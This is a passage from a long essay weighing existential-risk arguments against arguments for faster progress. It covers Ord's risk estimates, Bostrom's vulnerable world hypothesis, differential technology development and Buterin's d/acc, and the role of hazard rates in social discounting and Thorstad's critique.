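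The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, described another source of bias, which statisticians call the optimizer's curse. When someone makes rough guesses about many threats and ranks them, the top threat is likely to be one they overestimated. In titotal's simple model, this inflates the top estimate by a median factor of more than 50,000. Correcting for it would reduce Ord's figure for AI to about 1 in 500,000. The bias is real, but its size depends on the assumed size of the errors, and titotal called the result highly uncertain and the article not rigorous.

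In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers because his old estimates were so coarsely rounded that no risk had changed enough to alter them. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, since the worst emissions path no longer looked realistic and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expect from a given amount of carbon. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen, because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction had withdrawn.

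Ord saw no clear trend in the risk from pandemics or AI. Covid had exposed weak institutions but also shown that scientists could develop vaccines within a year. In AI, the largest technology companies had begun to race one another, but governments had started to take the danger seriously. He was also somewhat reassured that language models had learned a great deal about human values and did not, by default, pursue goals of their own. But he was judging the systems of early 2024, and he expected people to be able to build powerful agents out of them.

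### An urn of inventions

Ord's table includes dangers that nobody has identified yet. In *The vulnerable world hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) offered a way to think about them by comparing invention to drawing balls from a large urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons are not black balls, partly because they are hard to make. In his "easy nukes" thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had been easy to make.

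The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have little ability to stop individuals from preparing an attack, the world has little ability to solve problems that require every country to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that at least a few would use a destructive technology. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Progress Forum, quotes his threshold for devastation, which is the death of at least 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in global output. Humanity could recover from a disaster of that size, so a vulnerable world does not necessarily face an existential catastrophe.

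The vulnerable world hypothesis is not by itself a reason to slow technological development. Slower development would postpone a catastrophic technology without ruling it out, so delay helps only if people use the time to prepare. According to Bostrom, making a vulnerable world safe would generally require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He argued that the hypothesis gives people a reason to reconsider the risks and benefits of mass surveillance and a unified world order.

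Many progress advocates would consider such a remedy dangerous in itself, and Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a future that is permanently and dismally flawed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report a worry that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify authoritarian rule or pre-emptive war.

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the assumptions behind the urn. He told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that only the laws of physics can prevent people from creating more of it. If he is right, the balls have no fixed colour, because an invention that would ruin one society may be harmless to another that knows how to defend against it. Each discovery also changes which later discoveries are dangerous. Slowing the growth of knowledge would then leave people more exposed.

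This is a strong objection to treating invention as a lottery, but existential-risk scholars can accept that every danger has a solution and still doubt that people will always find it in time. Ord notes that the fastest vaccine before those for Covid had taken ten years, so faster science clearly saved many lives. But the pandemic still killed millions of people, and an engineered pathogen could spread as fast and kill a much larger share of those it infects.

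### Spending on progress and on survival

Wiblin's argument for working in neglected fields applies to existential risk as a whole. A commenter replying to Crawford observed that the world spends about 2% of its economic output on research and development, well over a trillion dollars a year, while almost nobody works on reducing existential risk. Ord had suggested 0.1% of output as a reasonable target, roughly what people spend on ice cream, and the commenter estimated that this would be about 1,000 times the current amount. These figures imply that the world spends about 20,000 times as much on research and development as on preventing existential catastrophe.

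The argument depends on diminishing returns. The first people to work on a problem can take the easiest and most valuable tasks, leaving the rest to those who come later. If every doubling of spending brought the same benefit in either field, an extra dollar would achieve 20,000 times as much in the smaller one. The real ratio could be far lower, because the count leaves out much spending that reduces the risk indirectly, such as public health, and because some problems are neglected for the good reason that nobody knows how to solve them.

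However, there are specific cases of neglect. When Ord's book appeared, the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, had a staff of four and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

This argument does not imply that people should slow technology down. The commenter who made it thought faster progress was probably good on balance, and claimed only that speeding it up was not the best use of the next dollar or career. Another commenter thought existential-risk scholars might spend all of a few million dollars on safety, but would not spend all of trillions on it, because the best safety projects would run out.

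A third commenter saw a good case for delaying the kinds of biological research that most increase the danger from weapons. For AI, the commenter preferred funding safety research to a diffuse effort to slow the technology, because competitors would develop it anyway. Crawford supported work on AI safety and better safety in biological laboratories. He objected only to the idea that people should not try to accelerate progress in general.

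### Pascal's mugging

More fundamentally, Crawford suspected that their method had led existential-risk scholars to accept a bargain like the one in Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. If the reward is large enough, even a minute chance that the stranger is honest makes it look rational to hand over the wallet. Crawford asked whether, by Bostrom's logic, a 0.001% reduction in risk would justify a delay of 10,000 years. It would for a future of a billion years, since 0.001% of a billion years is 10,000 years.

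Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes an even more extreme claim from Bostrom's later work, that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives. That implies at least 10^16 future lives. The philosopher David Thorstad, who wrote the post, thinks such figures are too high by many orders of magnitude, partly because a persistently high risk would make the expected future much shorter.

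Several people answered Crawford that the probabilities are not tiny. If the risk this century is one in six, the case for reducing it is more like the case for wearing a seat belt than like Pascal's mugging. One commenter guessed that the AI safety community as a whole could lower existential risk by about three percentage points. Ord also told Wiblin and Koehler that nobody needs to talk about chances of one in 10^20 to explain why destroying everything people value would be bad.

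Crawford replied that what matters is how much a particular programme changes the total risk, not how large that risk is, and that the change may be minute. But the same is true of most worthwhile collective efforts. A single donation will almost certainly not decide a referendum on science funding, although the whole campaign may well do so. Progress advocates also rely on small effects when they value a tiny increase in the growth rate by compounding it over centuries.

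This answers the charge of mugging if the combined effort lowers the risk by a few percentage points. But the commenter who estimated three points said the figure was off the top of their head, and nobody has measured the effect. Another participant would in principle trade 10,000 years for a 0.001% reduction in risk, but noted that in practice almost anyone with a clever plan and a request for a billion dollars could make a 0.001% chance of success sound plausible.

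The other main reply was that few existential-risk scholars hold the pure utilitarian view. Bostrom addressed his conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* to utilitarians and did not say everyone should adopt it. According to one commenter, Bostrom rejects a comparable trade in his book *Superintelligence*, where he would reserve one galaxy out of millions for humanity even if other minds could get more well-being from its resources. The same commenter would not accept a 10-million-year delay, and the deaths of people whom advanced technology might have kept alive, for a 0.001% reduction in risk.

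Scholars who give up the pure view also lose its exchange rate between risk and delay, and they have not agreed on another. Cowen's principle does not provide one either.

Concern for people alive today can nevertheless justify much safety work. On Bostrom's 2003 figures, sudden extinction would take an average of 40 years of life from each of six billion people, or 240 billion years in total. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 2.4 billion years on average, as much as preventing 60 million early deaths. The commenter who refused the 10-million-year delay argued similarly that work on AI and biological risks then helped the present generation more, per unit of effort, than a general push for progress could. The commenter expected the returns on safety work to fall as spending on it grew, which would make efforts to speed up growth more competitive.

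## Positions between the two that would change which technologies come first

One position between the case for growth and the case for survival is that the order of inventions matters more than their overall pace. For example, a vaccine is worth far more if it exists before the pathogen it protects against. Having both ten years sooner makes people no safer from that pathogen if the pathogen still comes first.

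Suppose a dangerous technology adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe until a defence arrives 20 years later. The cumulative hazard over the gap is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%. If both inventions arrive ten years earlier, the gap and the chance of survival stay the same. If only the defence arrives ten years earlier, or only the dangerous technology arrives ten years later, the gap halves and the chance of survival rises to 95.1%. Speeding up all research by a constant factor would also shorten the gap, but that is a separate argument for speed.

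### Differential technology development

In 2002, Bostrom introduced the idea of "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He thought bans were unreliable because somebody will probably build any technology that has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned object copies itself in the wild. He thought people have more influence over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their sequence, than over whether they are developed at all.

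Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for people who fund and regulate research. They would look at many technologies together and change their relative timing, delaying or halting those that increase a risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a later chapter based partly on that paper, describes three kinds of risk-reducing technology:

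- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. An example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that makes it harder to misuse a nuclear weapon.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the source of the danger, as seat belts and airbags do in cars.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Sandberg takes seriously the conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research stops. But the order could still vary. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas.

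Low-emission energy is the main precedent for deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. After ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, a module costs about 11% of its original price. Early buyers who paid high prices therefore helped make panels cheap sooner. But the process took decades, and solar power had a huge potential market, which many safety technologies lack.

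### Vaccines and detection before engineered pathogens

The clearest example is in biology, where Bostrom wanted research on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics to advance while governments delayed biological weapons for as long as possible. By 2023, someone could design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory and receive the physical product within five days.

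A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with a list of known pathogens. Such a list can miss a new design, so Sandberg wants research into better screening methods. He thinks benchtop machines, which let laboratories make DNA themselves, will need new safeguards too. If a pathogen still gets through, sewage monitoring might reveal it early, and a vaccine against a whole class of viruses might already offer some protection.

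Cleaner air has the advantage that nobody has to identify the pathogen first. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect four others. If filtered air halves that number, and masks and testing prevent 60% of the remaining infections, each case leads to

4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8

new ones, and the outbreak shrinks. These percentages are only an illustration, but they show how several imperfect defences can together stop an epidemic. They also have to be in place beforehand, because nobody can refit the world's buildings in the first month of a pandemic.

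### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, combined this approach with a distrust of central power and called the result "d/acc" in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin agrees with accelerationists that regulators delay too many medicines, but he doesn't share their enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks depends on trusting the strongest country to be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

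He would speed up defences in four areas:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail. He expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Biological defence includes air filters, germicidal ultraviolet light, cheap tests, and vaccines that people can manufacture locally.
- Cyber defence includes secure chips, hardened operating systems and cryptography.
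- Information defence helps people judge what is true, for example through prediction markets or Community Notes, a system in which users of a social network add context to misleading posts.

Buterin begins his argument for decentralisation with Switzerland, whose government he thinks is unusually dispersed partly because of the country's mountains. Communities that are easy to defend can protect themselves, so they have less need of a powerful protector. Where attack is easy, he expects a period of conflict that ends in rule by the strongest.

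In *d/acc* (2025), a restatement a year later, he added that central authorities can be the source of danger. His examples come from Covid. Research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne, and vaccine mandates caused a political backlash. The first example is weaker than the other two because the origin of the virus is still in dispute.

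Bostrom and Buterin both want defensive technologies to come first, but they disagree about whether strengthening the state counts as defence. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing because it could help governments enforce safety rules. Buterin fears that AI-assisted surveillance could let a small group control a country permanently.

Decentralised defence also has gaps. DNA screening works poorly if customers can switch to a supplier that doesn't screen, so somebody has to enforce it. Projects that avoid central control are also hard to run as businesses, and Buterin concedes that many need continuing support from donors. One donor is Balvi, which he says began with a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021. It funds work on airborne disease and requires every project to be open source.

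The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, which leaves too little time to build these defences. He conceded that the 2023 essay had offered no specific way to slow dangerous work. He now proposed legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability was not enough, he would support a temporary worldwide cut in computing power. He regards both measures as stopgaps, since what requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

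### Rowing and steering

Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, drew a broader distinction in a 2021 blog post that compared the world to a ship. Rowing means helping the ship reach its current destination faster, for example by promoting science and growth in general. Steering means looking ahead and trying to reach a better destination. Karnofsky thought rowing had done a lot of good but steering deserved more attention than it was getting.

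Ways to steer progress include differential technology development, treaties and laws. Steering progress overlaps with adding to it, because someone who invents a better vaccine does both. Progress advocates need not object to this. In her exchange with Crawford, Collier suggested that his side sometimes treats progress as something people can only speed up or slow down. Crawford agreed that this view is too simple, but he doubted that people know enough to steer well.

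### Can anyone tell which technologies protect?

Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, lists technologies that can reasonably go in either category.

| Technology | Why it might protect | Why it might endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces that can strike back after an attack | They deter others from attacking | They can devastate a country |
| A shield against long-range missiles | It stops incoming missiles | A country behind it may be readier to strike first |
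| Brain–computer interfaces | They may help people keep up with AI | Companies or governments could use them to control people |
| Vaccines | They prevent disease | An attacker could withhold them from its enemies |
| Geoengineering | It may limit global warming | It could disrupt the Indian monsoon |

Nielsen found that well-informed people often call it obvious which technologies are protective, then give opposite answers. Bostrom's first paper, for example, recommended getting superintelligence early, partly because it would speed up defences against self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people now regard work on superintelligence as protective, and Crawford cites the passage as evidence that it is hard to predict which danger will matter most. Nielsen wonders whether people simply classify technologies by the threats they hear most about at the time.

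Specialists have also misjudged technologies they were reviewing or building. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo in 1954. The bomb's designers knew they were building a weapon, but they expected a yield of 6 megatons and it yielded 15.

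Sandberg replies that prediction is often unreliable but not always impossible, and that some conditions make it easier. One is that the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Another is steady improvement. The cost of reading DNA keeps falling, so it is easy to foresee that people will struggle to keep their genomes private. When a technology spreads slowly, people can also watch what it does and add protections, as they did with cars.

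The objection is therefore strongest against plans that classify whole fields, and AI is the hardest case because it can help both attackers and defenders. The objection is much weaker against narrow measures such as fire-resistant building materials, which Nielsen accepts as clearly protective. He recommends that independent evaluators from different backgrounds keep reassessing each line of work, and suggests prediction markets might help.

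### Can one country steer alone?

A country that slows its own research may only move it elsewhere. In 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders continued to support it, several states offered their own money to keep laboratories from moving abroad, and research went on worldwide.

Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide on a ban and enforce it. Human reproductive cloning stayed rare because demand was low. The American attempt in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption largely failed because code is easy to copy. Biological weapons are worrying because an attacker might need only a small laboratory.

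Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Like the locks on a house, a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop someone determined. One country can also have great influence when an industry depends on a single supplier. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's lead was surprisingly hard to copy, and he thought a rival might need well over a decade to catch up.

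Speeding up a defence requires much less agreement than stopping a danger. Suppose 20 countries independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. But if 20 funders independently consider a useful defence and each has only a 5% chance of seeing its value, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 64%. Sandberg takes this as a reason to concentrate on the half of the strategy that speeds up useful defences. The calculation assumes that one funder can afford the project, which is plausible for a screening programme but not for one on the scale of the Apollo programme.

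### When one discovery serves both uses

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that no one could separate useful from harmful technology for long. He wrote that the two lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs" (quoted in Clancy 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). Military secrets lasted perhaps five years, and he expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade.

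Clancy, an economist who was then at Open Philanthropy, replies that a few years' delay could now be very valuable. He imagines a philanthropist whose grants speed up science and give terrorists new biological weapons before advanced AI can supply a defence. A short delay might prevent the attack altogether. This depends on AI arriving soon and helping defenders more than attackers. Nielsen points out that if AI helps attackers more, its arrival makes matters worse, although he has come to think it plausible that people will need superintelligence for defence.

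A protective technology may also depend on the same discovery as the danger it protects against. Slowing that discovery would delay both, and once the danger exists, slowing the field would leave people exposed for longer. It then makes more sense to change how the technology is developed. For example, some researchers have proposed self-spreading vaccines for wild animals, which could stop diseases before they reach humans but would release an engineered virus into the environment. Sandberg suggests instead delivering the vaccine without a virus, or making the modification impossible to inherit.

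Protections of this kind work best if engineers include them from the start. After the US government required coded locks on nuclear weapons, the military resisted them for years and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

### Programmes that try it

Groups close to existential-risk studies have worked mainly on biology and AI. SecureBio, a nonprofit co-founded by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, runs the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which sequences genetic material from sewage to look for pathogens, including ones new to science. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

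On the progress side, the Institute for Progress published *The Launch Sequence* in 2025, a collection of proposals for directing AI towards science and security. One of them, the Great Refactor, would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source software in a programming language that prevents a common class of security flaws. Entrepreneur First, which backs new founders, created a programme called "def/acc" for startups working on defensive technology, and 80,000 Hours promoted it alongside its interview with Buterin.

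These efforts partly answer Crawford's complaint that people praise the idea only in the abstract, because each involves building something specific. Nearly all speed up the development of a defence, and none requires persuading a rival to stop. Their success will depend on whether the defences are widely used before the corresponding dangers arrive, which a working prototype cannot show.

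## Discounting the future and the yearly chance of catastrophe

Economic growth and protection against catastrophe both bring most of their benefits long after the spending on them. The value of those benefits today depends on the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which policymakers mark down future costs and benefits. Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, calculated that one unit of money arriving in 50 years is worth 0.61 units today at a rate of 1%, 0.14 at 4%, 0.03 at 7%, and less than 0.01 at 10%.

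Governments have used rates across this whole range. The United States applied 10% to public investments for twenty years and lowered the rate to 7% in 1992. But nuclear waste rules that require the chance of a leak over 10,000 years to be very small imply almost no discounting.

### The Ramsey rule

Economists usually build the social discount rate from a formula named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

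r = δ + ηg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much. The remaining term, δ (delta), combines two very different reasons for discounting, so it helps to split it:

δ = ρ + h

Pure time preference, ρ (rho), discounts well-being simply because it comes later. The hazard rate, h, accounts for the chance that a catastrophe leaves nobody to enjoy the benefit. After T years, growth multiplies the value of an extra pound by exp(−ηgT), the chance that anyone is there to spend it is exp(−hT), and pure time preference adds a factor of exp(−ρT). Multiplying the three factors gives a total yearly discount rate of ρ + h + ηg.

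The growth term applies to money, not lives. An extra thousand pounds benefits a rich person less than a poor one, but a rich person's death is no smaller a loss. According to Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020), the British government used a rate of 3.5% for projects lasting up to 30 years. Over a century, that rate would reduce a benefit to about 3% of its value. This may be sensible for toll bridge revenue, but most of the discount does not apply to the value of humanity's survival.

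### The case against pure time preference

Cowen and Parfit argued against pure time preference in a 1992 essay, "Against the Social Discount Rate". They asked readers to imagine learning, just after turning 21, that they would soon die of cancer because Cleopatra had once wanted a second helping of dessert. Hardly anyone would accept that the death matters less because Cleopatra lived long ago. Yet at a pure discount rate of only 1% a year, one death in her time would count for as much as roughly 440 million deaths 2,000 years later.

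Cowen and Parfit argued that none of the reasons people give for discounting is really about time. Later generations may be richer, forecasts may be wrong, and money invested now may grow. Each can justify giving a particular future benefit less weight, but none changes by the same percentage every year. Returns on investment, for example, matter if people can set money aside now to compensate whoever they harm later, which is impossible if the harm is a death.

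Cowen has described *Stubborn Attachments* as an attempt to work out the broader implications of Parfit's argument for a zero rate of pure time preference. Bostrom and Ord also reject pure time preference, so progress advocates who follow Cowen agree with existential-risk scholars here. A positive rate would weaken both sides' arguments. At 1% a year, an endless future at constant well-being would have only as much weight as 100 undiscounted years, so neither the compounding of growth over centuries nor the survival of humanity over millions of years would matter much. Cowen puts growth first because he expects civilisation to last for a shorter time than existential-risk scholars do, which is a disagreement about h, the yearly chance of catastrophe.

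### Arrow's defence

The best-known defence of pure time preference comes from economists who recognise the strength of the case against it. Arrow accepted that when people live is morally irrelevant, but he thought that treating every generation equally would require the present one to give up too much.

He took the argument from another economist, Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose that only the first generation can make a certain investment, and that every unit it gives up produces a small benefit for each later generation forever. Without discounting, the loss to the first generation is finite and the total gain is infinite, so however much that generation has already given up, it should give up more.

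In a more realistic version, every generation can invest at the same constant return. Ramsey had shown that the best share of income to save is then 1/η, whatever the return. Arrow cited estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, which implies saving at least two-thirds of all income. He called this an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation" and tentatively proposed a pure rate of about 1%. With η at 1.5 and growth of 2%, his social discount rate came to

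1% + 1.5 × 2% = 4%.

However, a pure rate of 1% does little to solve Arrow's problem. With pure time preference, the best savings rate in his model becomes (α − ρ) ÷ (ηα), where α is the return on investment. If the return is 5%, a pure rate of 1% lowers the required saving only from 67% to 53% of income. Lowering it to 20% would take a pure rate of 3.5%. The required saving is so high largely because the model assumes that returns never fall, however much people invest.

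Arrow's argument also supports limiting sacrifice better than it supports discounting well-being. Suppose a measure today would prevent a million deaths in 500 years. At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, those deaths would count as only about 6,900, even if preventing them required almost no sacrifice from anyone. A society can cap the share of income that any generation has to give up without treating later deaths as less important.

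Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, defends pure time preference by appealing to partiality. He argues that just as parents may favour their own children over strangers, a generation may be entitled to care more about itself and its near descendants. He observes that moral philosophers broadly agree on a pure rate of zero, but suggests they have neglected reasons of this kind. In a talk on the subject, he described a version he called "discounting for kinship", in which partiality fades as family ties loosen. Parfit had discussed this idea but, in Mogensen's view, had not refuted it.

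Arrow similarly suggested that people recognise a duty to treat all generations equally but do not feel bound to sacrifice themselves completely to it. Each generation therefore favours itself, although it would like its successors to treat one another as equals.

Partiality is a plausible reason for a parent to save for a child before a stranger. But it is a poor reason to discount the future at a constant yearly rate, because people have about as little connection with those who will live in 2,000 years as with those who will live in 1,000. A pure discount rate of 1% a year still gives the nearer group about 21,000 times as much weight as the more distant one.

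### The Stern Review's chance of extinction

The economist Nicholas Stern rejected pure time preference in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, but he kept a hazard rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the end of humanity. With η at 1 and growth of 1.3%, his discount rate was about 1.4%, and the Review recommended large and early cuts in emissions.

Many economists thought the rate was too low. William Nordhaus preferred a rate based on the long-run return to capital, which was several times higher. That dispute was mostly about whether market returns should guide public decisions. Market data do not clearly favour high rates. Arrow had noted that short-term US government bills returned only about 1% a year after inflation between 1889 and 1978.

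Other critics thought 0.1% was too high for a yearly chance of extinction. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng believed Stern had overstated it by a factor of at least ten, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If an event has a constant yearly chance h, the average wait for it is 1/h years, so Stern's rate implies an expected future of 1,000 years.

To convert an estimate for a whole century into a yearly rate, one takes the natural logarithm of the chance of survival, changes its sign and divides by 100. Ord's one in six leaves a 5/6 chance of survival, which gives

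h = −ln(5/6) ÷ 100 ≈ 0.18% a year.

| Estimate | Hazard rate per year | Chance of surviving a century | Expected future if the rate never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, all existential risks | 0.18% | 83% | 550 years |
| Stern Review | 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 years |
| Ng's correction, at most | 0.01% | 99% | 10,000 years |
| Natural extinction, likely upper bound | 0.000115% | 99.99% | 870,000 years |

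The last row shows the tightest bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, 1 in 870,000 a year. They found it consistent with the typical lifespans of mammal species and of humanity's extinct relatives. Ord's rate is about 1,600 times as high. If he is roughly right, people cause nearly all the present danger and can in principle remove it.

The hazard term therefore differs from the rest of the discount rate. Someone planning a sea wall can take h as given and multiply the future benefits by the chance that anyone will be around to receive them. But a programme to prevent engineered pandemics is meant to lower h, so discounting its benefits at a fixed hazard rate would assume that it fails. If the programme permanently cut Stern's rate from 0.1% to 0.09%, the expected future would lengthen from 1,000 years to about 1,111.

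The hazard term also applies only to events that would wipe out the benefit being discounted. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whose descendants would still live with the climate that earlier generations left them. Other species would probably survive even a biological attack that killed every human. A government that discounts damage to the climate or to other species at the full rate of existential risk therefore discounts it too much.

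### Why an uncertain hazard rate falls over time

*Extinction risk and longtermism* accepts Stern's rate as plausible over a century. Over 10,000 years, however, the rate implies a less than 1 in 22,000 chance of survival, which the paper finds far too low. The problem is that a fixed rate treats the hazard rate as certain when nobody knows what it is.

Suppose that Stern's 0.1% and Ng's 0.01% are equally likely to be right. The chance of surviving T years is then the average of the two survival curves:

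S(T) = ½ exp(−0.001T) + ½ exp(−0.0001T).

The constant rate that would give the same chance of survival is −ln S(T) ÷ T, and it falls as the period gets longer.

| Period | Chance of survival | Equivalent constant rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 94.7% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 years | 63.6% | 0.045% |
| 10,000 years | 18.4% | 0.017% |
| 100,000 years | 0.002% | 0.011% |

This is because a dangerous world rarely lasts long. If civilisation survives for 1,000 years, the chance that Stern's higher rate was right falls from 50% to 29%, and after 10,000 years it is close to zero. Distant benefits mostly arise in the safer world, so people should value them mainly at that world's rate. The calculation holds the danger in each possible world constant, so this result doesn't depend on civilisation becoming safer over time.

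The same reasoning applies to other parts of the discount rate. If the correct rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the simple average is 4%, but the equivalent constant rate is 2.3% over 50 years and 1.7% over 100. British government guidance has used a rate that declines in this way, and Oxera reports that it starts at 3.5% and falls for benefits more than 30 years away.

Some dangers may also disappear once people have survived them. The risk of an asteroid strike or a nuclear war is a state risk, which builds up with every year of exposure. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that superintelligent AI may instead be a transition risk, which comes from the step to a new technology and may not return if humanity survives it. Superintelligence may also be impossible to build. Whether it is possible is a fixed fact, so this uncertainty doesn't create a new risk each year.

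The post's author put the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the hazard rate stays at 0.1% forever, and a 5% chance that it soon falls to the upper bound on natural risk. The expected future is then about

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 870,000 ≈ 44,000 years,

and nearly all of it comes from the less likely case. When a reader asked why the figure was 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, the author called it a subjective judgement but felt confident that 0.5% was too low. Even 0.5% would raise the expected future to more than 5,000 years.

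### Thorstad's argument

Thorstad uses the hazard rate against the claim that preventing existential catastrophe is overwhelmingly important. In *High risk, low reward* he adopts several assumptions that existential-risk scholars share, including no pure time preference, and starts from a simple model that Ord had used. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk q of extinction. If V is the value of the future as seen from the start of a century, then

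V = (1 − q)(v + V).

If humanity faces the same extinction risk q every century and gains value v from each century it survives, the expected value of its future is V = v(1 − q)/q. A risk of 20% per century makes the future worth 4v, and a risk of 0.1% makes it worth 999v.

Now suppose we remove all the risk from the present century and leave later centuries unchanged. Humanity is then certain to gain v and to reach the next century, when its prospects are again worth V. The value of the future rises from V to v + V, so removing the risk is worth v, the value of one century of human existence, whatever q is. Removing a fraction f of the risk is worth fv.

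Halving a 20% risk is worth about the same as halving a 2% risk, which surprises people who expect risk reduction to be worth more when the risk is higher. Halving the 20% risk does save ten times as many futures, but each saved future is on average about a tenth as long, because later generations face the same high risk.

Under these assumptions, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a far shorter delay than Bostrom's 10 million years. If Ord's one-in-six risk applied to every century, one percentage point would be 6% of this century's risk, and removing it would be worth a delay of 6% of a century, or six years.

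This is still a lot. A century with eight billion people alive contains 800 billion years of life, so removing 1% of the century's risk would be worth eight billion of those years. Thorstad accepts that such work may be valuable but denies that it must outweigh everything else. He notes that a project that removed only a trillionth of the risk might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

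He also relaxes these assumptions for a project that removes a tenth of the risk. If the project does this in every future century, it is worth only five-ninths of v when the risk is 20% per century. Assuming that future centuries will be better or more populous raises the project's value more, but mainly when the risk is low. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from the present, removing a tenth of the present century's risk is worth about 4.5v at a risk of 20% per century and almost 50,000v at 0.2%.

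### Whether this is a time of perils

Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level and stay there. Reducing today's high risk can then be enormously valuable, because helping humanity through the dangerous period secures a long future as well as the next century. Thorstad calculated the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the perilous period.

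| Length of the perilous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

The perilous period has to be short, because humanity is unlikely to survive a long one even with some help now. The risk afterward also has to be very low. Thorstad asks why still more powerful technology should make the world safe if existential-risk scholars think new technology has made it dangerous.

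One answer is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. Thorstad replies that some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting humanity could make survival at most about twenty times as important to the group that decides. The risk would have to fall 200-fold to get from 20% to 0.1%. This reply understates what unity could do, because a united world would also have fewer wars and arms races. But Thorstad is right that Ord and Sagan, who popularised the phrase "time of perils", do not explain how greater wisdom would reduce the risk by that much.

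Settling other planets might protect people from asteroids, but he doubts that it would stop engineered diseases or hostile AI. He gives more weight to the economic argument that richer societies will buy more safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) have since developed this argument in a new model in *Existential Risk and Growth*.

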